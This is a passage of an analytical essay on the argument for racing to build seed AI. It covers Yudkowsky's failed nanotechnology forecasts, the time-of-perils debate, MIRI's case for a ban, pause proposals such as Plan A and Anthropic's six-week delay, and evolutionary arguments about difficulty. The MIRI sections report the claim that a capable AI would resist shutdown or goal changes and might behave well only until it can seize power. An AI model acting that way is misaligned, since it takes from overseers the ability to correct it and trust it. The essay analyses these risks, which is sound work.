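Yudkowsky first estimated a 95% chance that nanotechnology would arrive between 2002 and 2020, with 2012 as the midpoint. He then moved the midpoint to 2010 or earlier because of new breakthroughs and investment. By 2020, no laboratory was close to a working assembler, and AI had advanced much further.

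On Yudkowsky's own figures, AI had only about a 6% chance of coming first without a special effort, assuming that its date was as uncertain as nanotechnology's and that the two dates were independent. His date for uploading had even weaker support. He had taken it from a paper by the nanotechnology researcher Ralph Merkle, but an opponent in the 1999 exchange pointed out that Merkle had given no such date. Yudkowsky rechecked, found that Merkle was writing about mapping the brain's wiring, and admitted that he might have the wrong source. The plan he announced five months later still used 2040.

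The failure of the nanotechnology forecast is little evidence about the risk from engineered viruses or nuclear war, so it does not show that the whole argument was a false alarm. There is also a selection effect, since nobody would be alive to record a deadline that proved correct. But this is a weak defence of the forecast, because survivors in a world on the brink of nanowar should at least have seen assemblers coming close to working.

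Mistaken deadlines can justify taking enormous risks. Suppose that waiting would make AI perfectly safe but let nanotechnology arrive first. Building AI at once is then better whenever *q*, the risk from AI, is less than *n*, the risk from nanotechnology. Someone who thinks nanotechnology has a 90% chance of destroying humanity should accept an 89% risk from AI, but if the true figure is 5%, that is a terrible choice. Yudkowsky expected nanotechnological weapons to destroy the world if nobody intervened, and concluded that humanity could not "afford to be picky, at all" about what kind of superintelligence it got. If he had hit his target, humanity would have taken that gamble to escape a danger that had not appeared a decade later.

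Yudkowsky later reversed his position and now wants a worldwide ban on advanced AI. He still warns about nanotechnology, but as a weapon that an AI might use. *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, a critical look at the idea, quotes his scenario in which an AI builds microscopic machines that copy themselves using solar power.

The dangers that Bostrom now says could make waiting more dangerous come partly from AI. He lists new biological weapons, swarms of autonomous drones, political breakdown and a major war over AI, all of which could arrive before superintelligence. He thinks the world is more likely to become deadlier than safer at that stage, and so favours short pauses. Faster AI progress would bring these dangers closer along with superintelligence, whereas it was not supposed to bring nanotechnology closer. Faster progress might still help by shortening the period between AI that can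 make such weapons and AI that can defend against them, much as Trammell and Aschenbrenner found for technology in general. That is a narrower claim than Yudkowsky made in 2000, and it gives no reason to speed up AI before the dangerous period begins.

### Would advanced AI end the danger?

The race is worth winning only if seed AI makes humanity much safer, which is premise 2 of the race argument. The philosopher David Thorstad has challenged a broader form of this premise, the "time of perils" hypothesis, which holds that existential risk is high now but will soon become very low and stay that way. He argues that this substantial claim about the far future needs its own argument. A high risk today is no evidence that the risk will later be low. Unless the risk falls and stays low, surviving the present danger does little to secure humanity's long-term future, because later dangers could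 still destroy it.

The fall in risk would have to be very large. At a constant risk of 0.2% a year, humanity can expect to last about 500 years. If AI cut that risk tenfold, this would rise to 5,000 years, which is still short compared with the roughly 300,000 years our species has existed. For an even chance of lasting another million years, the yearly risk would have to fall to about one in 1.4 million, almost 3,000 times lower. A smaller fall would be enough for Bostrom's 2026 argument, because the benefits he considers go to people now alive and would be large even if safety lasted only a few centuries.

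The best reply to Thorstad is in Bostrom's 2003 paper, which gives a reason the safety might last. Bostrom thought the first superintelligence might well have no rival and could block any attempt to stop it from achieving its main goal. It would also have no reason to change that goal, since it would then be less likely to achieve it. If the goal was to protect humanity, the protection could last as long as the machine did. Treaties and good government are less durable, because each generation has to maintain them.

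This answers the objection if humanity builds one unrivalled system with the right goal. However, Bostrom limited his claim about stable goals to machines with a definite, clearly identified top goal, and today's leading systems get their behaviour from training and have no such goal written into them. The first superintelligence might also have rivals. In 2026, Bostrom wrote that it was unclear which AI developer was ahead, and that any lead was only a few months.

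If several states or companies have superintelligence at about the same time, each could use it to design weapons as well as defences. Safety would then depend on whether the defences worked and arrived in time. In 1999, Yudkowsky guessed that nanotechnology weapons would come nine months before even the shields against nanotechnology accidents.

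## The case that AI is the greater danger and difficulty is welcome

From 1996 to 2000, Yudkowsky wanted a superintelligence of any kind, as fast as possible. He later recalled, in *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, that he had seen all progress towards one as "a pure good without a hint of danger". He assumed that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out what was right and do it. In an early message quoted in *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo*, he gave humanity at most a 30% chance of survival, but he saw nanotechnology as the threat.

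Around 2000 he began to study what he called Friendly AI, an AI whose goals are good for people. At first this work was only a backup in case his assumption about morality was wrong. Researchers now call the general problem alignment, which means giving an AI the goals its builders intended.

In January 2001, Yudkowsky wrote that humanity's chance of survival was the product of three probabilities: that AI comes before nanotechnology, that Friendly AI is possible, and that the first group to build AI makes it friendly. The product of the last two is 1 − *q* in the notation of the race argument. He thought he knew how to build a Friendly AI, so winning the race against nanotechnology seemed to matter most.

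Yudkowsky's view changed sharply in late 2002. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he described looking back at the AI he had proposed in 1997 and realising that, so far as the design made sense at all, it would have killed everyone. He had built careful arguments for accepting the risk, but he saw that he "was not being graded on a curve" and that even the best project in the world could kill everyone.

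This does not refute the argument for racing, by which even a very dangerous AI is the better bet if nanotechnology is worse. But Yudkowsky's estimate of *q* had risen, which made waiting until somebody knew how to build AI safely more attractive. He suspected that being overtaken seemed more real to the researchers who feared it than killing everyone by mistake.

One commenter, whom another reader addressed as Shane Legg (later a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind), objected that making AI safe would probably take longer than building it, so anyone who insisted on solving safety beforehand would be unlikely to be the first to build AI. He also thought that people working on safety without a concrete AI design would miss important things.

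### The argument today

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky helped found in 2000 to build seed AI, now wants a worldwide ban on superintelligence. *The Problem* (2025) sets out MIRI's case, starting with the claim that AI will not stop at human ability. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and the program AlphaGo Zero went from no skill at Go to far beyond any human player in three days.

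MIRI then argues that a very capable AI will pursue goals persistently, because long and difficult tasks require it. The chess program Stockfish changes its plans whenever an opponent interferes, but it keeps playing to win. An AI that pursued a real-world goal in the same way would have reason to resist anyone who tried to switch it off or change its goal, since either would make success less likely.

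The most important step in the argument is that an AI's good behaviour does not reveal which goal produced it. Developers train an AI by adjusting its internal numbers until its behaviour looks right. MIRI compares this with evolution, which selected people for having descendants and produced people who like sweet and fatty food. That taste was a good guide to nutrition until people invented junk food. A superintelligence whose goal only resembled the intended one could similarly go wrong once it had new options, and it would compete with people for the resources they need to live. MIRI also thinks engineers could not fix this by trial and error, because the first serious failure could kill everyone.

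*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president Nate Soares, makes the same case for general readers. They mean the title literally for any superintelligence built with anything like present methods. *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* stresses that this claim is stronger than saying the risk is "worryingly high".

MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction at "upward of 90%" unless governments respond aggressively. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, has suggested 10% over 20 years as a reasonable figure for governments to use, but has said he personally thinks the risk is above 50%. Jan Leike, who then co-led OpenAI's work on aligning superintelligence, said in 2023 that it was probably between 10% and 90%.

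These numbers are judgements, and MIRI's would be hard to change with evidence gathered in advance. If an AI might behave well only until it can seize power, good behaviour by today's systems offers little reassurance. That worry is reasonable, but it means MIRI's estimate depends heavily on theory and analogy.

People outside MIRI have also called for a halt. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reported that Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, thought AI might take over within 6 to 12 months and wanted a pause until alignment and security were much better.

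### How the race argument turns round

If *q* is high, the race argument reverses and difficulty becomes an advantage. When seed AI is easy, markets and governments build it before anyone knows how to align it. When it is very hard, they may lose patience and stop, which is now a good outcome. Even if they continue, safety researchers get more time without anyone having to enforce a delay. If effort grows at 5% a year, making a hard problem ten times harder delays its solution by about 46 years.

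A ban uses coordination to prevent seed AI, whereas Yudkowsky's industry plan of 2000 needed many people to work towards it. The ban is harder to sustain in one respect, because everyone must refrain and a single defector can defeat it.

Whether a ban on seed AI could be enforced depends less on the total research effort required than on the size of the smallest project that could succeed. Seed AI might take a million years of research to invent and then run on a laptop, in which case a ban would be almost impossible to enforce once most of that research was done. If it always needs a vast data centre, inspectors can look for buildings that use as much electricity as a small city.

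In 2001, Yudkowsky thought the world's networked computers were already powerful enough for AI. He argued that stopping progress would therefore not be enough, and that people would have to push technology backwards and keep it there forever. His belief that seed AI needed little computing power was a reason to reject a ban. Training today's leading systems takes many thousands of specialised chips, which makes a ban much more practical than it seemed then.

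However, this advantage may not last. Suppose better methods halve the number of chips needed each year. A system that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 100 in ten years, few enough to hide in an ordinary office building. A ban on large training runs would then have to become a ban on some kinds of research, which would be much harder to enforce.

### When waiting pays

Whether waiting pays depends on how fast *q* falls. If people build seed AI after *t* years, the earlier formula for humanity's chance of coming through safely, (1 − *q*)*P*, becomes

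*S* = exp(−*ht*)(1 − *q*),

where *q* is the transition risk at that time. Waiting a little longer multiplies the chance of reaching the launch by slightly less than 1, and the chance of surviving the launch by slightly more. Differentiating the logarithm of *S* shows that *S* rises as long as

yearly fall in *q* > *h*(1 − *q*).

The right-hand side is how much the risk of catastrophe during a year's wait reduces humanity's chance of success. A catastrophe destroys only the chance humanity would otherwise have had, so *h* is multiplied by 1 − *q*. With *q* at 20% and *h* at 0.2%, the reduction is 0.16 percentage points. Waiting a year raises humanity's chance from 80% to about 80.8% if safety work cuts *q* by 1 point a year, but lowers it to 79.9% if safety work cuts *q* by only 0.1 points.

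| Transition risk *q* | Yearly fall needed, *h* = 0.2% | Yearly fall needed, *h* = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.19 points | 0.95 points |
| 20% | 0.16 points | 0.80 points |
| 50% | 0.10 points | 0.50 points |
| 90% | 0.02 points | 0.10 points |

The more dangerous AI is, the less humanity loses by waiting. This explains why people who share MIRI's estimate of *q* are swayed so little by the threat of pandemics or nuclear war. Suppose *q* starts at 90% and falls by 1 point a year for 80 years. Humanity's chance of survival rises over that time from 10% to 77% if *h* is 0.2%, and to 40% even if *h* is 1%.

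The condition covers only the next year of waiting, so it can give the wrong answer when progress comes in jumps. If 20 years of research achieve nothing and then a discovery cuts *q* from 20% to 10%, the condition fails in every year before the discovery. Waiting the full 20 years is still worthwhile at *h* = 0.2%, since it raises humanity's chance from 80% to 86%.

Nobody has measured how fast *q* falls. Legg's objection suggests that it may hardly fall while researchers have no advanced AI to study, and Bostrom's 2026 timing model assumed that safety work would go fastest once the AI was ready. MIRI accepts that alignment could take several generations of researchers. A slow fall justifies waiting if *q* is 90%, but may not if *q* is 5%.

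### Plans to stop or slow AI

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) compares four ways governments might respond to advanced AI. Barnett and Scher both work at MIRI, and the ratings in the table are their own judgements. "Lock-in" means a harmful regime or set of values becomes permanent.

| Scenario | How it works | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
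| Off Switch and Halt | Countries build the means to monitor and stop advanced AI, then stop it together | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | The American government races to build advanced AI first and then controls AI worldwide | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | Companies continue with little regulation | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Countries hold back because rivals would sabotage any project that got ahead | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

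The argument for the American project is a version of the old race argument, with China in place of nanotechnology. Barnett and Scher reject it mainly because winning would not make the AI safe. Mutual sabotage needs less trust, but each country must be able to see and interfere with its rivals' work. Security would therefore have to keep out terrorists while still letting in foreign spies.

They favour the off switch, partly because governments could agree to build one before they agreed to use it. It would consist of a register of advanced chips, a limited number of monitored sites and a procedure for shutting them down. It could also help against terrorism or a lesser AI accident. However, their low risk ratings are for a halt that works, and they list the difficulty of achieving one separately.

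MIRI has since drafted a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and forbid dangerous research, but people could keep using existing, safe AI. Because the two governments do not trust each other, much of the proposal concerns verification.

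The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, prefers to slow AI down without stopping it for long. Its "Plan A", published as *AI 2040* (2026), is a scenario in which the United States and China make a deal in 2029 and superintelligence arrives in 2040. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) announced the plan as a recommendation, not a forecast, and estimated that superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without a deal.

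Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains how the deal would work. Only a few companies design advanced AI chips and only a few factories make them, so the two governments could control where new ones go. They would trace existing chips by checking sales records and looking for large data centres, which the planners estimate would find 98.5% of them. The chips would then move to licensed sites where each country could inspect the other's work. The monitoring equipment would take another year or two to develop.

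Both countries would raise a shared limit on AI ability together, then stop in the mid-2030s, when AIs would be about as capable as the most brilliant people. These AIs would work on alignment inside sealed data centres, where guards and other AI systems would watch them closely. MIRI considers it unsound to use unaligned AI for this work. The disagreement matters a great deal for the waiting condition, because millions of AI researchers might lower *q* much faster than a few thousand human ones, but only if people could trust the results.

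Plan A also has a deadline. Astral Codex Ten warns that arms control agreements break down, as the nuclear deal with Iran did after barely two years. A country that hid 1.5% of its chips might achieve runaway AI progress after a little over a decade. Training would also keep getting cheaper, until a university had enough hardware for a dangerous project. The plan therefore depends on alignment researchers using a decade or so well, whereas MIRI wants a halt that can last as long as they need. Plan A also assumes that America makes only good decisions, so its success in the scenario is weak evidence that it would work in practice.

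### Is coordination as hard as people think?

Katja Grace, who leads the research group AI Impacts, thinks that people give up on coordination too easily. In *An easy coordination problem?*, Grace (2026) pointed out that the heads of four leading AI companies had all described AI as a huge danger: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. She asked what would prevent a joint pause if these four wanted one. They are rich, clever and well connected, and could presumably get a meeting with China's leader. Hassabis was also on a world champion team at Diplomacy, a board game about negotiating alliances.

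Events five months later gave her some support. In September 2026, Amodei called for the industry to slow down. Altman, Musk and Hassabis had publicly agreed by that night, according to *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026). Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had opposed the idea two days earlier, and neither Washington nor Beijing took it up at the time. In July, 1,386 staff of leading AI companies had asked the American government to support international work on ways to slow AI development deliberately (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026).

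But the executives had agreed to slow down, whereas Grace was asking about a pause. It is also easy to say yes in public. The employees' statement describes intense pressure on every company and country not to slow down alone, and a handful of executives cannot remove that pressure by agreeing that it exists. *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?* (2025), an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a related problem, in which politicians tend to assume that engineers will make AI safe, while people in the industry expect regulation to do it.

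### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, soon provided a small test of what one developer would do alone. In late November 2026, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces his explanation that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect it better from theft. No incident had prompted the delay, which he called "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

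The effect on AI progress was probably much smaller. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reported that the AI Futures Project's model estimated a median resulting delay of only 2 to 3 days in dangerous capabilities, which he thought was slightly too low. Anthropic had postponed one training run but had not stopped its other research.

Amodei also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly better model to help develop future ones, which would deliberately lengthen the generation time of the self-improvement loop. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same model to estimate the effect on when superintelligence would arrive. The delay is modest because researchers carry on with the previous AI, which is only slightly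 worse.

| Measure | Estimated delay | What it delays |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2 to 3 days | Dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks | Full automation of AI research |
| 14-day wait for every new model | 37 days | Superintelligence |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | About 2 months | Full automation of AI research |
| 60-day wait for every new model | 126 days | Superintelligence |
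| 15% cap on computing power for research into more capable AI | About a year | Runaway AI progress |

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives the last estimate and proposes that independent auditors check how companies use their computers. Larsen and Dean also belong to the AI Futures Project, so all these figures depend on one group's view of how AI progress works, but they consistently suggest that small delays at single companies achieve little. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) had hoped to gain an extra year or two.

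However, the case for the six-week delay does not depend entirely on its length. If *q* is 20% and *h* is 0.2%, a three-day wait lowers humanity's chance of survival by about 0.0013 percentage points, so even a tiny improvement in safety would justify it. The greater drawback is that Anthropic gives up part of its lead. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, also noted that Anthropic was moving a significant number of researchers from improving AI's abilities to alignment and safety.

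Critics thought this was far too little. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compared AI developers to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Häggström thought the driver needed to stop, but Amodei's first essay had seemed to him like an offer to slow to 50, and the second like an offer to slow to 85. Lifland wants a pause as soon as possible, both to gain time and to convince China that the United States is serious about a deal.

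A company acting alone can delay for only about as long as its lead. Amodei says the American lead over China is rarely more than 6 to 12 months, while Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years. If Lifland is right, even all the American companies together could not wait long enough without an agreement with China. The delay shows that a leading developer will make some sacrifice without a law or a treaty, but it is little evidence of whether any of them would make one large enough to matter.

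### The price of a pause

A pause leaves humanity exposed to every danger that a successful AI might have ended. Plan A's ten-year delay adds a 2% chance of catastrophe if *h* is 0.2%, and 9.5% if *h* is 1%. For the delay to reduce the total risk when *q* starts at 20%, safety work during those years has to bring *q* below 18.4% in the first case and 11.6% in the second. Astral Codex Ten favours Plan A but accepts that a delay can become too long as the risk from AI falls and the risks from pandemics, war and political decay add up. It puts that point decades away, not centuries.

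Enforcement has its own dangers. Governments with the power to inspect every large data centre might abuse it, and even Barnett and Scher rate the risk of lock-in under their preferred halt as middling. If companies kept making chips during a pause, they could use the stockpile to advance AI suddenly when the pause ended. Plan A addresses this by controlling chip production, but that makes the agreement more intrusive.

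Amodei's main objection to a pause is that others would not stop. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. He also believes that developers can make the risks very small by making good choices.

The waiting condition can include this objection. Let *b* be the yearly chance that a less careful builder finishes first, and let *q*ᵣ be the transition risk if that happens. Waiting now pays only if

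yearly fall in *q* > *h*(1 − *q*) + *b*(*q*ᵣ − *q*).

Suppose a careful builder's AI carries a 20% risk (*q*), a careless rival's carries 50%, and the rival has a 10% chance of finishing first each year (*b*). The new term then adds 3 points to the yearly fall in *q* needed to justify waiting, nearly twenty times what the background risk adds at *h* = 0.2%. A safety programme that cuts *q* by 1 point a year would no longer be enough unless a treaty made *b* much smaller.

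If the careful builder's risk is 90% and the rival's is 95%, the new term adds only half a point, and the same safety programme does justify waiting. MIRI's position is close to this second case. It thinks nobody who builds a superintelligence with present methods will control it, so it matters little whether a democracy or a dictatorship builds it. Amodei thinks careful builders can do much better than careless ones, so he sees losing the lead as far more dangerous.

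## Arguments from evolution, brains and the history of software

The race argument and its rival both depend on how hard seed AI is to build. For decades nobody had AI systems capable enough to measure, so people drew conclusions from animals, brains, earlier inventions and the mathematics of computing. Researchers can now test many of those conclusions against recent large trained models.

### Evolution as a guide to difficulty

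Evolution produced human intelligence without any plan, by keeping chance mutations that helped animals reproduce. Engineers can plan, so perhaps they could produce similar intelligence much faster. The roboticist Hans Moravec compared this to flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible long before people mastered it.

In his 2002 paper on general intelligence, Yudkowsky explained that planning helps so much because a designer can add all the parts of an organ at once. Evolution can't assemble an organ whose parts are useful only together unless each part first spreads for some other reason. If an eye needed five genes and each occurred independently in 20% of a population, only one animal in 3,125 would inherit all five.

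Yudkowsky also thought a program would have lasting advantages over a brain. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, lists several from the 2002 paper. A program could have a sense for source code, just as people have sight, and could inspect and alter its own smallest parts. It could also add hardware to itself and pass memories and skills directly to other programs.

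Companies can copy a trained model, with all its skills, onto thousands of machines. But neither the model nor its makers can read the billions of numbers behind its behaviour the way a programmer reads code. Self-inspection, which was central to the original idea of seed AI, has been slow to develop.

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, asked whether engineers could rerun evolution on a computer. They put the number of neurons in all the world's animals at about 10²⁵, a deliberately high estimate. Simulating a billion years of those neurons' activity in one year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second, depending on how detailed the simulation was. The fastest supercomputer of the time managed 10¹⁶, and they thought even another century of progress at the usual rate would not close the gap. Engineers could avoid much of nature's waste, such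 as the contest between immune systems and parasites, but Shulman and Bostrom could not tell whether that would reduce the computation by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude.

Developers did not need to rerun evolution to build systems that can write, program and reason across many subjects. The largest known training runs of 2025, which produced such systems, used a few times 10²⁶ operations in total, about a trillionth of the lowest estimate for a year-long rerun. Training is more efficient than evolution partly because it calculates which way to adjust each of the model's parameters, while evolution relies on random mutations. Training also starts from an enormous body of human writing, so part of the reduction in computation comes from minds that evolution had already produced.

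Even a perfect version of the evolutionary argument would be stronger evidence about human-level AI than about seed AI, because evolution produced people, and people have not yet redesigned their own brains.

### Why evolution's success proves less than it seems to

Our own existence can't show by itself that intelligence is easy to produce, because anyone who asks how hard it is for intelligence to evolve must live on a planet where it did. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate this observation selection effect with two imagined universes. In one, most planets with life eventually produce human-level intelligence, while in the other only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ does. Evolved thinkers in both universes would find that evolution had succeeded on their own planet.

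Philosophers disagree about what to conclude in such cases. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, people should reason as if they were a random member of some group of observers, such as all intelligent beings. Every member of that group comes from a planet where intelligence evolved, so the fact that it evolved on Earth favours neither universe.

The Self-Indication Assumption is the further rule that people should favour theories on which more observers exist. A universe where intelligence evolves easily would contain about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many people in our position as one where it evolves with difficulty, which overwhelms almost any other evidence. Even if the fossil record made the hard universe a trillion trillion times as probable as the easy one, someone who accepts this rule should still risk ten billion dollars to win a cent by betting on the easy one.

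That is a strong conclusion to draw from the mere fact that we exist. If we start by giving any chance to the idea that there are infinitely many observers like us, the same rule also implies that we should be certain of it. Shulman and Bostrom accepted that many people would object to such conclusions, and looked for evidence in the details of evolutionary history.

The selection effect guarantees that intelligence evolved among our own ancestors, but not that anything like it evolved in other lineages. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny worm-like creature with a very simple nervous system that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses still evolved good memories, visual communication and tool use. Crows, whose line separated from ours about 300 million years ago, also make tools. A captive crow named Betty, without any training, bent a straight wire into a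 hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. If several separate lineages acquired such abilities, the path from a simple nervous system to a clever animal can't depend on extraordinary luck at every stage.

This evidence has limits. All these animals inherited neurons, which evolved only once, and they may share other crucial features that are less obvious. Eyes evolved in many lineages, for example, but they all use a family of proteins that the common ancestor already had. An octopus's brain might also work in a way that can't be extended to human-level thought, just as a chess program can't be extended to running a business. No other surviving species has reached the human level, although this may be because humans got there first and drove their closest competitors to extinction.

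Shulman and Bostrom thought it conceivable that early neurons were extraordinarily hard to design in some hidden way. Large models have made that much less likely, because their artificial neurons do little more than add up weighted numbers and apply a simple rule to the total, yet networks of them learn a very wide range of skills.

The physicist Brandon Carter took the timing of evolution as a sign that intelligence is rare. Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and will probably stay habitable for about another billion, so intelligence arrived roughly 80% of the way through the available time. If intelligence usually evolved quickly, we should expect to have appeared much earlier, so it probably takes far longer than most planets have.

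But the same timing limits how many improbable steps there can have been. Call a step hard if it would normally take longer than the planet's whole habitable life. The chance of completing *n* hard steps in order within time *t* is proportional to *t*ⁿ. Among the planets that succeed at all, the fraction that finish in the first 80% of the time is therefore

0.8ⁿ.

That probability is 21% for seven hard steps, about 1% for twenty and one in five billion for a hundred, so Earth's history is difficult to reconcile with a long series of such steps. Under the model, it is also very unlikely that more than one hard step occurred in the 6 million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees.

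The calculation limits the number of hard steps, but not how hard each one was. The economist Robin Hanson illustrated this by imagining people who have an hour to pick five locks, and supposing that we hear only from those who succeed. A lock that would normally take a million years to pick would seem to have taken about a quarter of an hour, because only people who opened it quickly finished in time. Even one hard step could therefore have been nearly impossible for evolution, and perhaps for engineers too.

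### Hanson and Yudkowsky on where ability comes from

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects an argument that began in blog posts in 2008. Yudkowsky thought a single AI was likely to become far more capable than everything else within weeks or hours, which they called "foom". Hanson expected AI to transform the economy, but through many systems and companies improving together.

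Yudkowsky drew part of his case from human evolution. The human brain is only about three times as large as a typical primate's of our size, and the later stages of its evolution did not take vastly longer than the earlier ones. Small improvements in brains therefore seemed to bring huge gains in ability, with no sign of a slowdown up to the human level. Hanson attributed most of the gain to culture. Once people had language, they could pass on what they learned, and a million years of accumulated knowledge made them powerful. He thought a group of people with somewhat better brains would still lose to the rest of us if they had to start from nothing in a forest. In a later conversation that AI Impacts summarised, he said language and culture had come from several modest improvements to the brain.

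Hanson's favourite example from the history of software was Douglas Engelbart. In 1962, Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools, which is close to seed AI with people in the loop. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and linked documents to an amazed audience. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Engelbart had been right about what computers would become, but his tools never made his team radically more productive. Hanson concluded that useful tools need "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

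Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was only weakly self-improving, since better tools left the team's brains unchanged. He compared strong self-improvement to reinvesting the interest on a bond, which makes the money grow exponentially, whereas the total paid out grows only linearly if the owner spends the interest every year. He thought that an AI improving itself would probably either stall or explode, because steady progress at a pace people could follow would require exactly the right rate of diminishing returns.

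*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a review written when GPT-4 was new, compares the forecasts in the debate with later events.

| Question | Yudkowsky's view | Hanson's view | What has happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can people give AI common sense by typing in facts? | Almost no chance | A promising approach | Leading systems learn from data instead |
| Will AI arrive before computer copies of human brains? | Probably | Copies slightly more likely to come first | AI is far ahead |
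| Will advances in one AI help rival AIs? | Rarely, because designs differ too much | Yes, as designs become standard | Most leading systems share one basic design, and techniques spread quickly |
| How much computing power does AI need? | A 2008 desktop computer might be enough for a human-level mind | A great deal | Leading systems need enormous data centres |
| Does AI need humanity's accumulated knowledge? | A good enough design could do without most of it | Yes | General systems learn from vast amounts of human writing |
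| How many big insights remain? | About ten, or perhaps only one or two | Few big ones, but thousands of small ones | Many small improvements, though people disagree about what counts as big |

The reviewer thought Hanson did a little better overall. Hanson's forecasts about shared designs and computing power held up well, and they bear directly on whether one project could suddenly get far ahead of the others.

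However, Hanson made one very bad forecast about how AI would acquire knowledge. After Eurisko, Lenat decided that AI programs learned slowly because they knew too little, and he spent the rest of his career on Cyc, a huge collection of facts that people typed in by hand. Hanson found this reasonable and expected AI to make use of Cyc well before it could make use of ordinary human writing. He called it "pure fantasy" to think that feeding raw data into the right design could produce human-level intelligence. Hanson was right that knowledge mattered, but large language models got it from ordinary writing and never needed Cyc.

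Yudkowsky has since claimed that simple, general systems such as GPT-3 support his side. The reviewer searched the debate's 700 pages and found no clear forecast of such systems. His 2002 paper instead describes intelligence as a system of many specialised parts and blames AI's earlier failures on the search for a single simple principle. AlphaGo Zero is better evidence for his side, since it surpassed every human player without studying any human games. But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner. DeepMind's later program for StarCraft II, a war game in which players can't see everything their opponent does, began by imitating human players.

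The estimates of how many insights remained were too imprecise to test, because neither man said beforehand how to count them. The transformer, the neural-network design behind most leading models, might count as one large insight or as a combination of several older ones.

Large companies built today's systems by training fairly general designs on huge quantities of data and making thousands of improvements along the way. The systems did not come from a small team's elegant design or a hand-built store of knowledge. This supports the third premise of the race argument, that effort produces progress at a fairly steady rate. It also makes abandonment less likely, because when a field advances by small improvements, companies have something to sell at each stage.

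Hanson's examples are weaker evidence of how fast AI would improve later, because in them people took decades to supply the thousands of small insights needed. If AI systems can supply such insights themselves, they might solve the same long list of problems in far less time.

### The complexity brake

In 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves gave a different reason to expect slow progress. They were replying to the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who expected AI to transform civilisation by 2045. They argued that the closer scientists look at a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need to describe it, a problem they called the complexity brake. A computer chip contains billions of identical transistors, but evolution and experience have shaped each circuit in the brain separately, so every advance in understanding the brain reveals more to explain.

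AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* summarizes Allen and Greaves's argument that to write the software for human-level AI, people must understand the brain scientifically, copy it, or create something equivalent from scratch. They thought researchers were far from success by any of these routes and were not speeding up enough. AI Impacts objected that Allen and Greaves had measured neither the rate of progress nor the distance left. Without both, we can't conclude from slow progress that researchers will miss a particular date.

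Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, replied that people can model and simulate things they don't understand. With a good enough scan, engineers might copy a brain without knowing how it thinks. Allen and Greaves's answer, as reported in Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity*, was that a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy would not be enough to simulate its flight, because the programmer would also need to know how the parts work together. So far, they have been right that a scan is not enough to copy a brain.

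But Cannon's broader point describes trained models very well. According to passages reproduced in *Existential risk from AI*, Allen and Greaves thought that the necessary software required "a scientifically deep understanding of cognition". Developers now build highly capable systems without that understanding. They choose a design and a measure of success, and training finds the details. The forecast about 2045 remains open because none of these systems has yet reached self-sustaining improvement, but its main supporting argument has proved wrong about general ability.

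The brake might still apply to AI research if each advance takes more work than the last. *The Complexity Brake*, a blog post that quotes the 2011 article, extends the idea to cancer and macroeconomics. One commenter answered that the world had also seemed hopelessly complex until Newton simplified it. Science clearly includes both increasing difficulty and simplifying discoveries, so the brake is little use for forecasting unless someone can say how strong it is in a particular field. For AI, researchers can try to measure its strength from the returns to research.

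### Mathematical limits

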